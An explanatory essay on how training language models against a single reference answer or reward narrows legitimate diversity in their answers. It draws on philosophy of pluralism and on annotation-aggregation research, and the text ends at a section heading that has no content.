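# Training against a single reference answer and the loss of legitimate diversity in model answers

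## How models are trained toward one reference answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to answer questions in several stages of training. At most of these stages, the training data contain a single target for each question, either one example answer to imitate or one scale for scoring every possible answer. A single target suits arithmetic, but researchers disagree about its effect on questions that reasonable people answer differently, and especially about what happens to the less common answers.

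In an imaginary country, 60% of people think voting should not be compulsory (position A), 30% think it should be (position B), and 10% want it to be compulsory only in national elections (position C). These figures are made up for simplicity. The question of whether voting should be compulsory is a *prompt*, and the 60/30/10 split is an *answer distribution*, which means the probabilities of the different answers to one prompt. A model also has an answer distribution because it picks its words partly at random. Anyone can give a model the same prompt a thousand times, count how often it gives each position, and compare the result with the country's 60/30/10.

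### From continuing text to imitating an answer

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The product is a *base model*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages, describes its limitation: "A base model does not answer you. It continues you." Given the voting question, a base model might produce a forum reply, a newspaper paragraph or another exam question. Positions A, B and C will all appear among its continuations, but at rates that depend on who has written about compulsory voting and how often. Those rates need not be close to 60/30/10, so a base model is a poor measure of opinion, though it is a useful point of comparison for later stages.

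*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains this predictor to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts, attach a *reference answer* to each, and adjust the model so that the reference becomes more probable. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the sum of log π(y | x) over all the pairs in the dataset, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. Suppose a labeller who belongs to the 60% gets the voting question and writes a good short argument for A, which is added to the dataset as the reference answer. Probabilities must add up to one, so making this answer more probable makes other answers less probable overall. The dataset contains no argument for B or C under this prompt, and the entry would be the same if the whole country agreed with the labeller.

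The recipe became standard with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstration answers for a dataset of some 13,000 training prompts. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Escaping the Mode Lottery* that one response per prompt is still the norm, even for requests such as "write a function that sorts a list", which many different programs satisfy. The *modes* in their title are distinct kinds of answer that each hold a sizeable share of the distribution. With one response per prompt, it is partly luck which mode the model is trained on.

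Some training data does pair a prompt with several different answers. Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released all of it for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.3 million fine-tuning examples for the version that reasons before answering, with answers largely written by other language models. The paper marks several mathematics, science and programming collections as having prompts repeated with different answers, up to 16 times for a mathematics problem. It does not mark WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, in this way. The repetition is therefore mostly in subjects where different methods lead to one correct result, and an opinion question from a real user is more likely to have a single answer. It is not obvious how much this narrows a model's answers, because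 the model also learns from similar prompts.

### From imitation to scores

*Preference optimisation* replaces the demonstration with a comparison. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same prompt. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer one number, so that answers people preferred get higher numbers. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

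P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the model predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73% of the time, as it would for any two rewards that differ by 1.

That single scale can record a divided public as a small gap between A and B, but it can't record that one group prefers A and another prefers B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that pairwise comparisons may also hide the intensity of preference. A labeller who finds B slightly less well argued and one who finds it intolerable both record the same judgment, "A over B".

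In the last step of RLHF, developers train the language model to earn high rewards. They usually add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's answer distribution moves away from that of the *starting model*, the model as it was when this step began. Rafailov and colleagues say that one purpose of the penalty is to preserve variety, since without it the model can collapse onto single high-reward answers. How well the penalty does this depends on the mathematical trade-off between it and the reward.

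Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger steps for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. If the voting prompt comes with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one, training lowers B's probability directly, whereas in fine-tuning B was only missing from the training data.

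A person or a model may choose the answer that training favours. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that what the literature calls "human preferences" are annotators' judgements, but they also describe Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model supplies the rewards under a list of written principles. In the DPO data for Olmo 3's reasoning version, the chosen answer to each prompt came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from a much weaker model in the same family, with 0.6 billion. On a question about compulsory voting, the "preferred" position would then be whichever one the larger model happened to write, and the two answers would differ mostly in competence.

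In *reinforcement learning* with a checkable result, the model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and the reward is typically 1 or 0, so this method needs no comparisons. The single target is an answer key. For mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues compare the model's result with a reference answer and give a reward of 1 for a match. They also apply the method to ordinary conversation, with a second language model as a judge that gives a score between 0 and 1. For some chat prompts the judge sees a reference answer, and some of these references come from the fine-tuning data of an earlier model, Tülu 3. An answer written as a demonstration can therefore be reused as an answer key. If the key for the voting question argues for A, a judge may still reward a good case for B, but the only reference it has been given argues for A. For other chat prompts the judge scores quality without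 a reference. Olmo 3's training also drops the KL penalty at this stage, which Ettinger and colleagues describe as common practice.

When no program can check an answer, training often relies on a single reward scale. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, scores open-ended quality with one public reward model and deducts points from answers that are too long. Developers of commercial systems also repeat the training cycle, updating preference data, safety policies and reward models, so the effects of the four forms of target (demonstration, chosen answer, reward scale and answer key) accumulate in the finished product.

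There is a good reason to want a target sharper than public opinion. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. They argue that a model should know about it but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers. Both sides of the present dispute agree that a model should not repeat errors as often as people make them. But the argument applies to compulsory voting only if A is right in the way that the correction of a misconception is right. What makes variety legitimate needs a separate explanation.

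### Wording, content and stance

"Diversity" covers several things that move separately. Consider three answers to the voting question:

- "No. People have a right to stay at home."
- "I'd leave it voluntary, since forced voters tend to guess."
- "Compulsion is a mistake: fines for not voting fall hardest on the poor."

The answers in the first set differ in wording and in the reasons they give, but they all take stance A. The answers in the second set, "Voting should be compulsory", "Voting should not be compulsory" and "Voting should be compulsory in national elections", share nearly all their words but cover the country's whole range of positions. The first set therefore has more variety of wording and reasons than the second, but no *stance diversity*, which is the variety of positions taken.

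*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) draws a similar distinction between content diversity (what to say) and form diversity (how to say it). It observes that high form diversity with low content diversity is easy to produce, but that content rarely varies without some change in form. Stance is the part of content at issue in most arguments about pluralism.

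In trained models, too, one kind of diversity can increase while another falls or stays the same. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares Olmo 3's base model with the models trained from it. On prompts for short stories, the reasoning version's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), which covers essay feedback and mathematics problems for schools, fine-tuning smaller models cut the word overlap among their outputs by 12.6% and the similarity in meaning by 20.6%. The mix of instructional forms, meaning the kinds of feedback and of task, hardly changed, which the first two measures alone would not have shown.

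### Entropy, effective number and similarity

*Entropy* measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its options. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. For the imaginary country,

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90.

The figure is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often take its exponential, which gives the *effective number* of answers, here exp(0.90) ≈ 2.5. A population split 60/30/10 is about as varied as one divided equally among two and a half positions. An equal three-way split would give exactly 3, and unanimity exactly 1. If a model answers the voting question 90/8/2, all three positions still appear, but the effective number is only about 1.5. Researchers call a large fall of this kind during training *diversity collapse*.

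Entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which share, so a model that gives A 10% of the time and C 60% of the time also scores 2.5, even though it badly misrepresents the country. Small samples can also miss small groups. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, which was reasonable for their purposes, but a model that matched the country perfectly would still produce no C answer in about 18% of such batches (0.9 to the power 16).

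*Embedding similarity* measures how alike answers are without requiring somebody to sort them into positions, as entropy over positions does. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents a point in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. The cosine of the angle between two points measures how alike the two texts are, and the average over all pairs measures how alike the batch is. For example, suppose ten answers split six, three and one among positions A, B and C, and make the unrealistic assumption that answers with the same position have similarity 1 and all others similarity 0. Of the 45 pairs, 15 join two A answers and 3 join two B answers, so the average is 18/45 = 0.4. The Vendi Score, which Karouzos and colleagues also use, applies the entropy formula to the whole table of similarities and returns an effective number, which for these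 ten answers is again 2.5.

Real embeddings separate opposing positions less clearly, since "voting should be compulsory" and "voting should not be compulsory" share a topic and most of their words. If same-position pairs score 0.9 for similarity and opposed pairs score 0.8, the full 60/30/10 mixture averages 0.84 and complete unanimity averages 0.90. A change of style could easily hide that difference. One remedy is a classifier that judges whether two answers contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues ran both tests on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics. The embedding diversity of the reasoning version of Olmo 3 was 78% lower than the base model's, yet its answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed. The researchers could not determine whether that reflected several real stances or incoherence.

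Automatic diversity scores are of little use without a check on quality. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) warns that a random set of sentences can score as highly diverse. It also reports low agreement between form-based and content-based measures.

### The claims in dispute

Finding that a trained model repeats itself does not establish that training on one reference per prompt caused the uniformity. Pretraining, data selection and optimizing for reward could each produce the same repetition. The cleanest test would hold the base model and the prompts fixed and change only the number of references. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) raises a related objection to a well-known study of uniformity by Jiang and colleagues, which called for remedies in training without showing that any change to training would help.

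*Minority views lose most.* An increase in uniformity is not enough to show this, because a majority can grow at its rivals' expense in different ways. For example, positions A, B and C might start with 60%, 30% and 10% of answers. If A rises to 80% and the others shrink in proportion, B falls to 15% and C to 5%, so each loses half its share. If B falls to 20% and C to 0% instead, B loses a third of its share and C disappears. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring each position's share before and after training.

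*Pluralism among people suffers.* Testing this claim requires evidence from people as well as models, because the variety in a model's answers doesn't show whether users learn about other views. If a model answered every question about compulsory voting with the same fair summary of positions A, B and C, its answers would score as almost perfectly uniform, yet every user would learn about the minority positions. A model that gave the three positions in the same 60/30/10 proportions as the country's population could still give each user a single confident opinion and no sign that others exist.

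## When disagreement between answers is legitimate

People answer the same question differently for several reasons, and a language model should not treat all these reasons alike. Some people are mistaken. Others say the same thing in different words, have different tastes, interpret uncertain evidence differently, or want different things from society. All of these could contribute to a 60/30/10 split in answers about compulsory voting.

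### Five sources of variation

Nobody in this dispute wants a model to repeat errors, but a position can still be defensible after the errors behind it are corrected. Suppose some supporters of compulsory voting believe turnout in their country is 20%, when it is really 70%. Correcting the figure doesn't refute their position, because they may have other reasons for it.

Variety in wording matters only for some purposes. A model can give the boiling point of water in the same sentence every time without harm, but repeated wording is a nuisance in short stories, or in job applications that thousands of people write with one model.

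Training should preserve different answers to questions of taste, such as which present to buy for a parent, because no single answer suits everyone. But little is at stake in these questions, and a model that asks the user a question or two will usually do better than one that varies its suggestions at random.

Whether compulsory voting would make governments spend more on the poor is a factual question, but honest researchers may still disagree about the answer. A model should weight the competing hypotheses by the evidence for them, which may differ a lot from their popularity. One answer with rough probabilities may do this better than many confident answers that contradict one another. The variety of answers should shrink as evidence comes in.

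Conflicts of values would remain even if researchers settled every factual question. Two citizens can agree on what compulsory voting does to turnout and public spending and still disagree about the policy, because one cares more about the freedom to stay at home and the other about equal political influence. Most philosophical arguments for preserving disagreement concern cases like this.

*Legitimate diversity* is variety among answers that are each correct or reasonable. Entropy doesn't distinguish this variety from error. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that high entropy may reflect either genuine disagreement or unsupported uncertainty, and that a narrow answer distribution is appropriate where people strongly agree. On mathematics problems, researchers can measure how much of the variety lost in training was error because a program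 checks the answers, but no program can check answers about whether voting should be compulsory.

### What should vary in each kind of task

In *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort prompts rather than people's reasons for disagreeing. For each of eight kinds of task, they state which differences between answers a user would find meaningful. They call variation of this kind *functional diversity*.

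| Kind of task | Example | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer the model gives |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary six-sided die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors 196 has | The method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution |
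| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements such as plot and genre |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view or perspective |

A model asked to roll an imaginary die should produce each number equally often, because the prompt implies equal probabilities. A request to name any Spanish-speaking country doesn't imply particular probabilities, so it may be acceptable for the model to name the best-known countries more often.

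Jain and colleagues tested the idea on 300 prompts with GPT-4o, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Flash, collecting five answers per prompt under each method. Language models then judged whether two answers differed in the way that mattered for the task. On a sample of 225 pairs, these judges agreed with human labels 79% of the time, about as often as the two human labellers agreed with each other. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for diverse answers in general terms, it gave an average of about two distinct answers to questions that have only one correct answer. When the request explained what kind of difference suited the task, GPT-4o kept to one answer. On mathematics problems, the general request did little to produce different methods, while the specific request produced two or three. A general request for diversity can therefore add errors on some tasks and fail to produce useful variety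 on others.

Compulsory voting would fall in the last row of the table, next to the Mother's Day gift. This grouping is a weakness here, because a taste in gifts and a view about political freedom call for different treatment. Knowing that views may vary also doesn't settle which views are reasonable. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "objective" and "subjective" invite a philosophical debate, which they leave aside.

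### Mill's case for hearing the other side

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defends the expression of minority opinions whether or not the minority is right. He gives four grounds. A suppressed opinion may be true, and whoever suppresses it assumes infallibility. It may be mostly false and still contain a part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear anyone contest it will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. They may also forget what it means and repeat it without letting it affect what they do.

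The last two grounds would apply even if the reference answer were correct. Users who read only the case for voluntary voting (position A) might all be right and still be unable to explain why they were right to someone who disagreed.

Mill does not want disagreement on every subject. He makes an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, and he expects the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improves. He even suggests that human well-being can almost be measured by the number and importance of settled truths. But he regrets what learners lose when they have nobody left to argue with, and he wants teachers to find a substitute for that argument.

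Mill writes that a person should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers, who present them along with refutations. A model's neutral summary of positions A, B and C wouldn't meet this standard. But where real opponents are missing, Mill recommends inventing them and supplying the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. A language model could do this for anyone who asked.

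The comparison between a censor and a developer is limited, because Mill was attacking laws and social pressure that stopped people from speaking, whereas a model that never argues for position B leaves B's supporters free to publish. Mill also separates presuming that an opinion is true, because it has survived every attempt to refute it, from assuming its truth in order to prevent refutation. A developer who trains a model on answer A may only be presuming that A is true. Mill's remark that open conflict between parts of the truth is less dangerous than "the quiet suppression of half of it" applies better to developers. The extent of that danger depends on how many people take their arguments from the same few models and consult nothing else.

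### Disagreement without error

Mill shows why people should hear each other, but they may still disagree afterward. The American political philosopher John Rawls attributed this to what he called the *burdens of judgment*, obstacles to agreement that affect even sincere and competent people. The evidence on a question may be conflicting and hard to assess. People who agree on which considerations matter may give them different weights. Rawls writes that concepts "are vague and subject to hard cases" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*). A person's whole life shapes how they weigh evidence and values, and in a modern society lives differ a great deal. Finally, both sides may have different kinds of considerations in their favor, with no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

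Most of these burdens are easy to find in the voting debate. "Compulsion" might mean a prison sentence or a small fine, and people who have lived under a one-party state may hear the word differently from others. Rawls concluded that free societies will always contain many conflicting but reasonable doctrines, a condition he called *reasonable pluralism*, and that only oppressive state power could keep everyone committed to one. His explanation of disagreement doesn't require people to doubt their own views, so a developer can be confident in position A and still accept that position B is reasonable. According to *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism*, the philosopher Charles Larmore values the explanation because it avoids controversial commitments such as scepticism.

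Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, argued that the values themselves conflict. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he says that people face choices between "ends equally ultimate", and that pursuing some of these ends means sacrificing others. Better evidence and clearer thinking would not remove the sacrifice. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he adds that when values clash, it doesn't follow that some are true and others false. One person can believe in both justice and mercy and still find that they conflict. If Berlin is right, a country that chooses voluntary voting gives up some political equality, and one that chooses compulsory voting gives up some liberty. An answer that presents either choice as requiring no sacrifice is misleading. This particular criticism would not apply to a model that recommended the same choice every time but always acknowledged what that choice gives up.

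Berlin distinguished values from tastes. In a passage reproduced in Shunya's Notes' *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he rejects the idea that preferring kindness to concentration camps is like preferring coffee with milk. He says that the values a human being can pursue are finite in number, perhaps 26 or 74 or 122, and that a person who doesn't pursue one of them can still understand why someone else would. This suggests a rough test, that a disagreement about values is legitimate if each side can understand what the other is pursuing. Positions A, B and C all pass this test easily.

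Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies Rawls's argument to AI. Gabriel argues that any existing moral theory is very unlikely to capture the whole truth about morality. Even if developers did find the true theory, they could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so a powerful system built on it would impose values on people who reject them. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse for different reasons. Human rights are one candidate, since religious believers and secular philosophers can both support them on their own grounds. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, also note that technical work mostly deals with one person using one AI system and neglects alignment with a whole society.

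This argument doesn't rule out uniform answers. Gabriel is concerned with the principles that govern a system, and a fair principle, such as "never take sides on elections", could still produce them. Gabriel also denies that we can infer what AI ought to do from what people already believe, because people may be mistaken. That counts against training on the majority's view, and equally against treating the country's 60/30/10 split as correct simply because it exists. So the argument leaves open whether a model should cover all reasonable views in one answer, take whichever view a user requests, or match the population's proportions, the three forms of pluralism that Wu and Bodhwani distinguish.

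### The value of independent judges

Diversity also has a use when everyone wants the same thing, the correct answer. The classic argument comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Take a yes-or-no question and 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time. If they decide independently, the number of right judges, X, follows a binomial distribution, and the majority is right whenever X is at least 51:

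P(X ≥ 51) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98, summing over k from 51 to 101.

If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, an average of 60.6 are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. A wrong majority therefore requires a result roughly two standard deviations below average. If the panel is instead 101 copies of one judge, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time.

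Even partial copying makes a majority vote much less accurate. Consider 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time. If 31 of them copy a model that is also right 60% of the time, and the other 70 decide independently, the majority is almost certain to be right when the model is right. When the model is wrong, at least 51 of the 70 independent judges must be right to outvote the copiers, which has about a 2% chance of happening. Overall accuracy is therefore about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 61%, hardly better than one judge. With 11 copiers, it would be about 91%.

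Mill made a similar point without the arithmetic. He observes that people who distrust their own judgement rely on "the world", by which they mean the party, church or class they know. The causes that make a man an Anglican in London, he adds, would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. When a million people inherit a belief this way, their agreement is much weaker evidence for it than a million independent judgements would be.

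Condorcet's result depends on its assumptions. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, an independent majority would be right 2% of the time. A single good source can also beat a small panel. A majority of 11 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right about 75% of the time, so they would do better to rely on a model that is right 95% of the time. And drawing varied answers from one model does not create independent judges. If the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one on 40% of questions, most answers in a large sample for each of those questions will usually be wrong. Condorcet's argument supports having people think for themselves, and perhaps using models with different training, but it gives no reason to make one model more random.

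### If moral questions have right answers

The calculation assumes there is a correct answer. Whether the question "Should voting be compulsory?" has one depends partly on metaethics, the philosophical study of what moral claims are.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can still object to a single reference answer, because someone who believes that exactly one of A, B and C is right may want models to keep all three while nobody knows which. The reasons are the same as for an unsettled scientific question, and Condorcet's argument applies to both. A realist will expect the range to narrow as moral knowledge grows, as it has on slavery, which few people now want a model to present as an open question.

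Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. Relativism favours diversity between cultures, since it would have a model answer differently in different countries, but it can reduce diversity within a country. If the majority sets a culture's standards, the 10% who hold position C are mistaken, and a model need not preserve their view. If standards belong to individuals instead, the natural policy is to give each user the answer that fits their standards, which might mean that nobody meets a contrary view. Gabriel rejects what he calls a naive form of cultural relativism, partly because it would give whoever governs a territory the right to decide how people use AI there.

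Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes, such as approval, and do not describe facts. On the simplest version of this view, a reference answer for A passes on an attitude, and Condorcet's argument does not apply because there is no fact for a majority to discover. But nobody can dismiss B and C as factual errors either. Whether to keep them is also a matter of attitude, and an expressivist who values tolerance can defend keeping them as firmly as a realist can.

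None of the three theories determines how many answers a model should keep. This makes Rawls's approach attractive to developers, because it only requires them to judge whether people can reasonably disagree.

### The case for a single answer

Treating positions as equal when their support is unequal misleads people about the evidence. This objection is known as *false balance*. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, a model that presents "both sides" leaves the parent worse informed than one that answers no. The danger is practical, given the extra answers Jain and colleagues got from GPT-4o by asking for diversity in general terms.

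The usual reply is to separate facts from values. A model should state that human activity warms the climate, without offering an opposing view. But it should offer more than one view on how much people alive today should give up for future generations, because a single confident answer would present a disputed value judgement as a finding. The reply works less well where facts and values are hard to separate, as in advice on how to raise children.

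Expert consensus deserves weight for a similar reason. Most users can't evaluate the research on vaccines, so it makes sense to defer to those who can. Their consensus is strong evidence when they reached it independently, as Condorcet's argument explains. But experts have no special authority on questions outside their expertise. Political scientists can estimate how a fine for not voting affects turnout, but not settle whether equal turnout matters more than the freedom to abstain.

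Some views are too harmful to offer as one perspective among several, however many people hold them. Berlin, though a pluralist, names torture, the massacre of minorities and conviction without trial as acts that no court or sovereign could make acceptable. Gabriel, too, would constrain AI where a society widely supports practices that are oppressive or harmful to human life. Mill was more reluctant to rule out opinions as harmful. He argued that an opinion's harmfulness is as open to dispute as its truth, and that anyone who suppresses an opinion as harmful still claims to be infallible. These positions are easier to reconcile if a model may describe a view without advocating it. A history student needs to know why people supported persecution, and a model can explain their reasons without endorsing them.

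All these replies assume that somebody can say which views are reasonable. Gerald Gaus, in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, argues against Rawls that reasonable disagreement extends to most political issues, with only a few, highly abstract exceptions. Marxists, libertarians and religious fundamentalists disagree even about what counts as political. Codes of AI ethics have the same problem. Gabriel cites a review of 84 codes that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what the principles mean. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were poorly represented. Ziems and colleagues report that in AI projects, managers or clients with authority over the annotators often decide which values take priority.

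Developers could abuse the power to draw this line. That is not a reason to prefer a single reference answer, because training only on position A also draws a line, one that excludes B and C. A developer who names the acceptable positions at least gives critics a stated choice to dispute. Gabriel also discusses Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Behind the veil, a person who might turn out to hold position C would have good reason to refuse a rule that excludes views merely for being rare, but could still accept one that excludes calls for violence. The thought experiment helps less with cases such as a religious teaching on sexuality that believers consider reasonable and critics consider cruel. People could agree on the procedure and still disagree about whether that teaching should be excluded.

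## How many people's views become one reference

When position B on compulsory voting is missing from training data, the cause is more often a routine procedure that turns several people's judgements into one than an outright decision by developers that B is unreasonable, which is rare. The procedure may be a vote, an expert's ruling under written guidelines, the choice of a single writer, or a reward model fitted to many people's comparisons. These procedures remove different amounts of disagreement, and asking more people can increase the loss.

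### Majority votes

Most of the early research on this problem concerned labels, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. Several paid annotators label the same comment, and the dataset keeps the most common label. If no label has a majority, projects discard the comment or ask another annotator to break the tie, according to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a review of annotation practice.

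Suppose 30% of a population considers a certain kind of comment toxic, and a developer picks an odd number of annotators, n, at random. The 30% view becomes the label when more than half of the annotators hold it:

P(minority label) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

With three annotators, this is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027, or about 22%.

| Annotators per comment | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
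|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on which the 30% view becomes the label | 30% | 22% | 16% | 2% |

This is Condorcet's calculation applied to the minority. If the comments have correct labels and the 30% are mistaken, the fall to 2% is what the developer pays the extra annotators for. But if the 30% have noticed something that other people miss, the extra spending makes the reference more likely to leave it out.

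The loss matters more because some annotators are outvoted more often than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compares individual annotators with the majority using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For the label "disgust", kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. Some of them may have been careless or misunderstood the task. But carelessness would not explain why feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with ordinary crowd workers about hate speech, a finding that Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) cite in *Dealing with Disagreements*.

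Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also point out that voting can make labels inconsistent. Suppose 30% of annotators object to a phrase that appears in two posts, and a different group of three annotators labels each post. The two posts will get different labels about a third of the time (2 × 0.216 × 0.784 ≈ 0.34), even if every annotator is consistent.

### Guidelines and expert rulings

A developer can also have an expert settle each disagreement, or try to prevent disagreements with stricter guidelines. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) draws on experiments in which people read medical sentences and said how two highlighted terms were related. Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because annotators had to make choices they might not believe in. Guidelines from 2002, for example, required annotators to assume that geographic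 relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky going somewhere to escape the chaos in the nation's capital counts as evidence that she is located in the capital.

The medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. They were also more likely than ordinary workers to mark a relation that a sentence did not express, because they knew from their training that it was true.

If a guideline tells annotators to prefer answers that take no side in politics, supporters of A, B and C may all choose the same answer. Their agreement shows only that they followed the guideline. This is acceptable if the developer wants to apply one policy consistently, but it would be a mistake to later treat the result as evidence of what people think. Similarly, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) argues that reducing beliefs to a single label defeats the purpose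 of a dataset built to survey them.

### One writer per question

When one person writes the reference answer, there is no vote and no visible disagreement. Relying on one person was already common with labels. Aroyo and Welty report that the vast majority of examples, often more than 90%, are usually labeled by only one annotator because annotation is expensive. In their experiments, the spread of interpretations stabilized only at about 15 people per sentence.

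Across a whole dataset, however, having one person write each reference answer can preserve more variety than choosing it by vote. Suppose 1,000 political questions each divide the public 70/30. If a randomly chosen person writes each answer, about 300 answers will take the minority side. If randomly chosen panels of 25 decide by majority vote, only about 17 will. A dataset with one reference per question can therefore still include minority views, though it is unclear what a model can learn from them when they are scattered over different questions.

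The people who write reference answers are not a random sample of the public. About 40 people wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, and many reference answers now come from models. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and describes a shift from people producing labels to people checking a model's labels. Checkers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more work. Some workers also give the answer they think the client wants, for fear of losing pay. The review is openly critical of current practice and does not estimate how much training data these problems affect. If developers generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, the reference also reflects the scorer's preferences.

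### Disagreement as information

The objection to all these procedures began in research on labelling. Aroyo and Welty proposed to keep every annotator's choice and record the counts, a method they call *crowd truth*. If 15 workers all say that a sentence describes a drug treating a disease, the sentence is clear. If they split between "treats" and "prevents", it is probably vague, and a model should learn less from it. The method does not depend on Aroyo and Welty's further claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which would make it hard to call any label an error. The method also excludes some opinions. It treats workers as unreliable if they regularly disagree with the crowd and have no like-minded colleagues, so it protects a minority view only when several workers share it.

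*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term *human label variation* for plausible variation among labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. She divides existing methods into those that resolve variation, by voting or by deleting contested items, and those that learn from it. Deleting items wastes data and can make a model perform worse. But Plank says that telling errors from real variation remains an important challenge, so keeping every label also keeps some mistakes.

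Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested whether a model could learn each annotator's labels separately. They used 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Their model had one shared network for reading the post and a separate output predicting each annotator's label. A majority vote of these predictions matched the real majority label slightly better than a model trained on majority labels did, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 59.5 against 57.3. The spread of the predictions also showed where the real annotators disagreed. The method did less well on a dataset about emotions, where many annotators had labelled too few examples. Its scores on that dataset largely overlapped with those of the model trained on majority labels.

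A developer with a forecast for each annotator still has to decide whose forecast counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) makes this decision explicit by having the developer specify a jury, for example six men and six women with a certain ethnic mix. The system picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would label a new comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by the dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifications. Critics can at least see who is on a jury, although a developer can still choose a bad one and its majority can still outvote its minority.

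Some recent methods fall between using one label for everyone and building one model for each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with one another, so that data from people with similar views can be pooled. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a group found this way may predict choices well without matching any stable value or community. Smaller groups also have fewer observations each, which makes it easy to infer differences that people don't have.

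### Pooling comparisons into one reward

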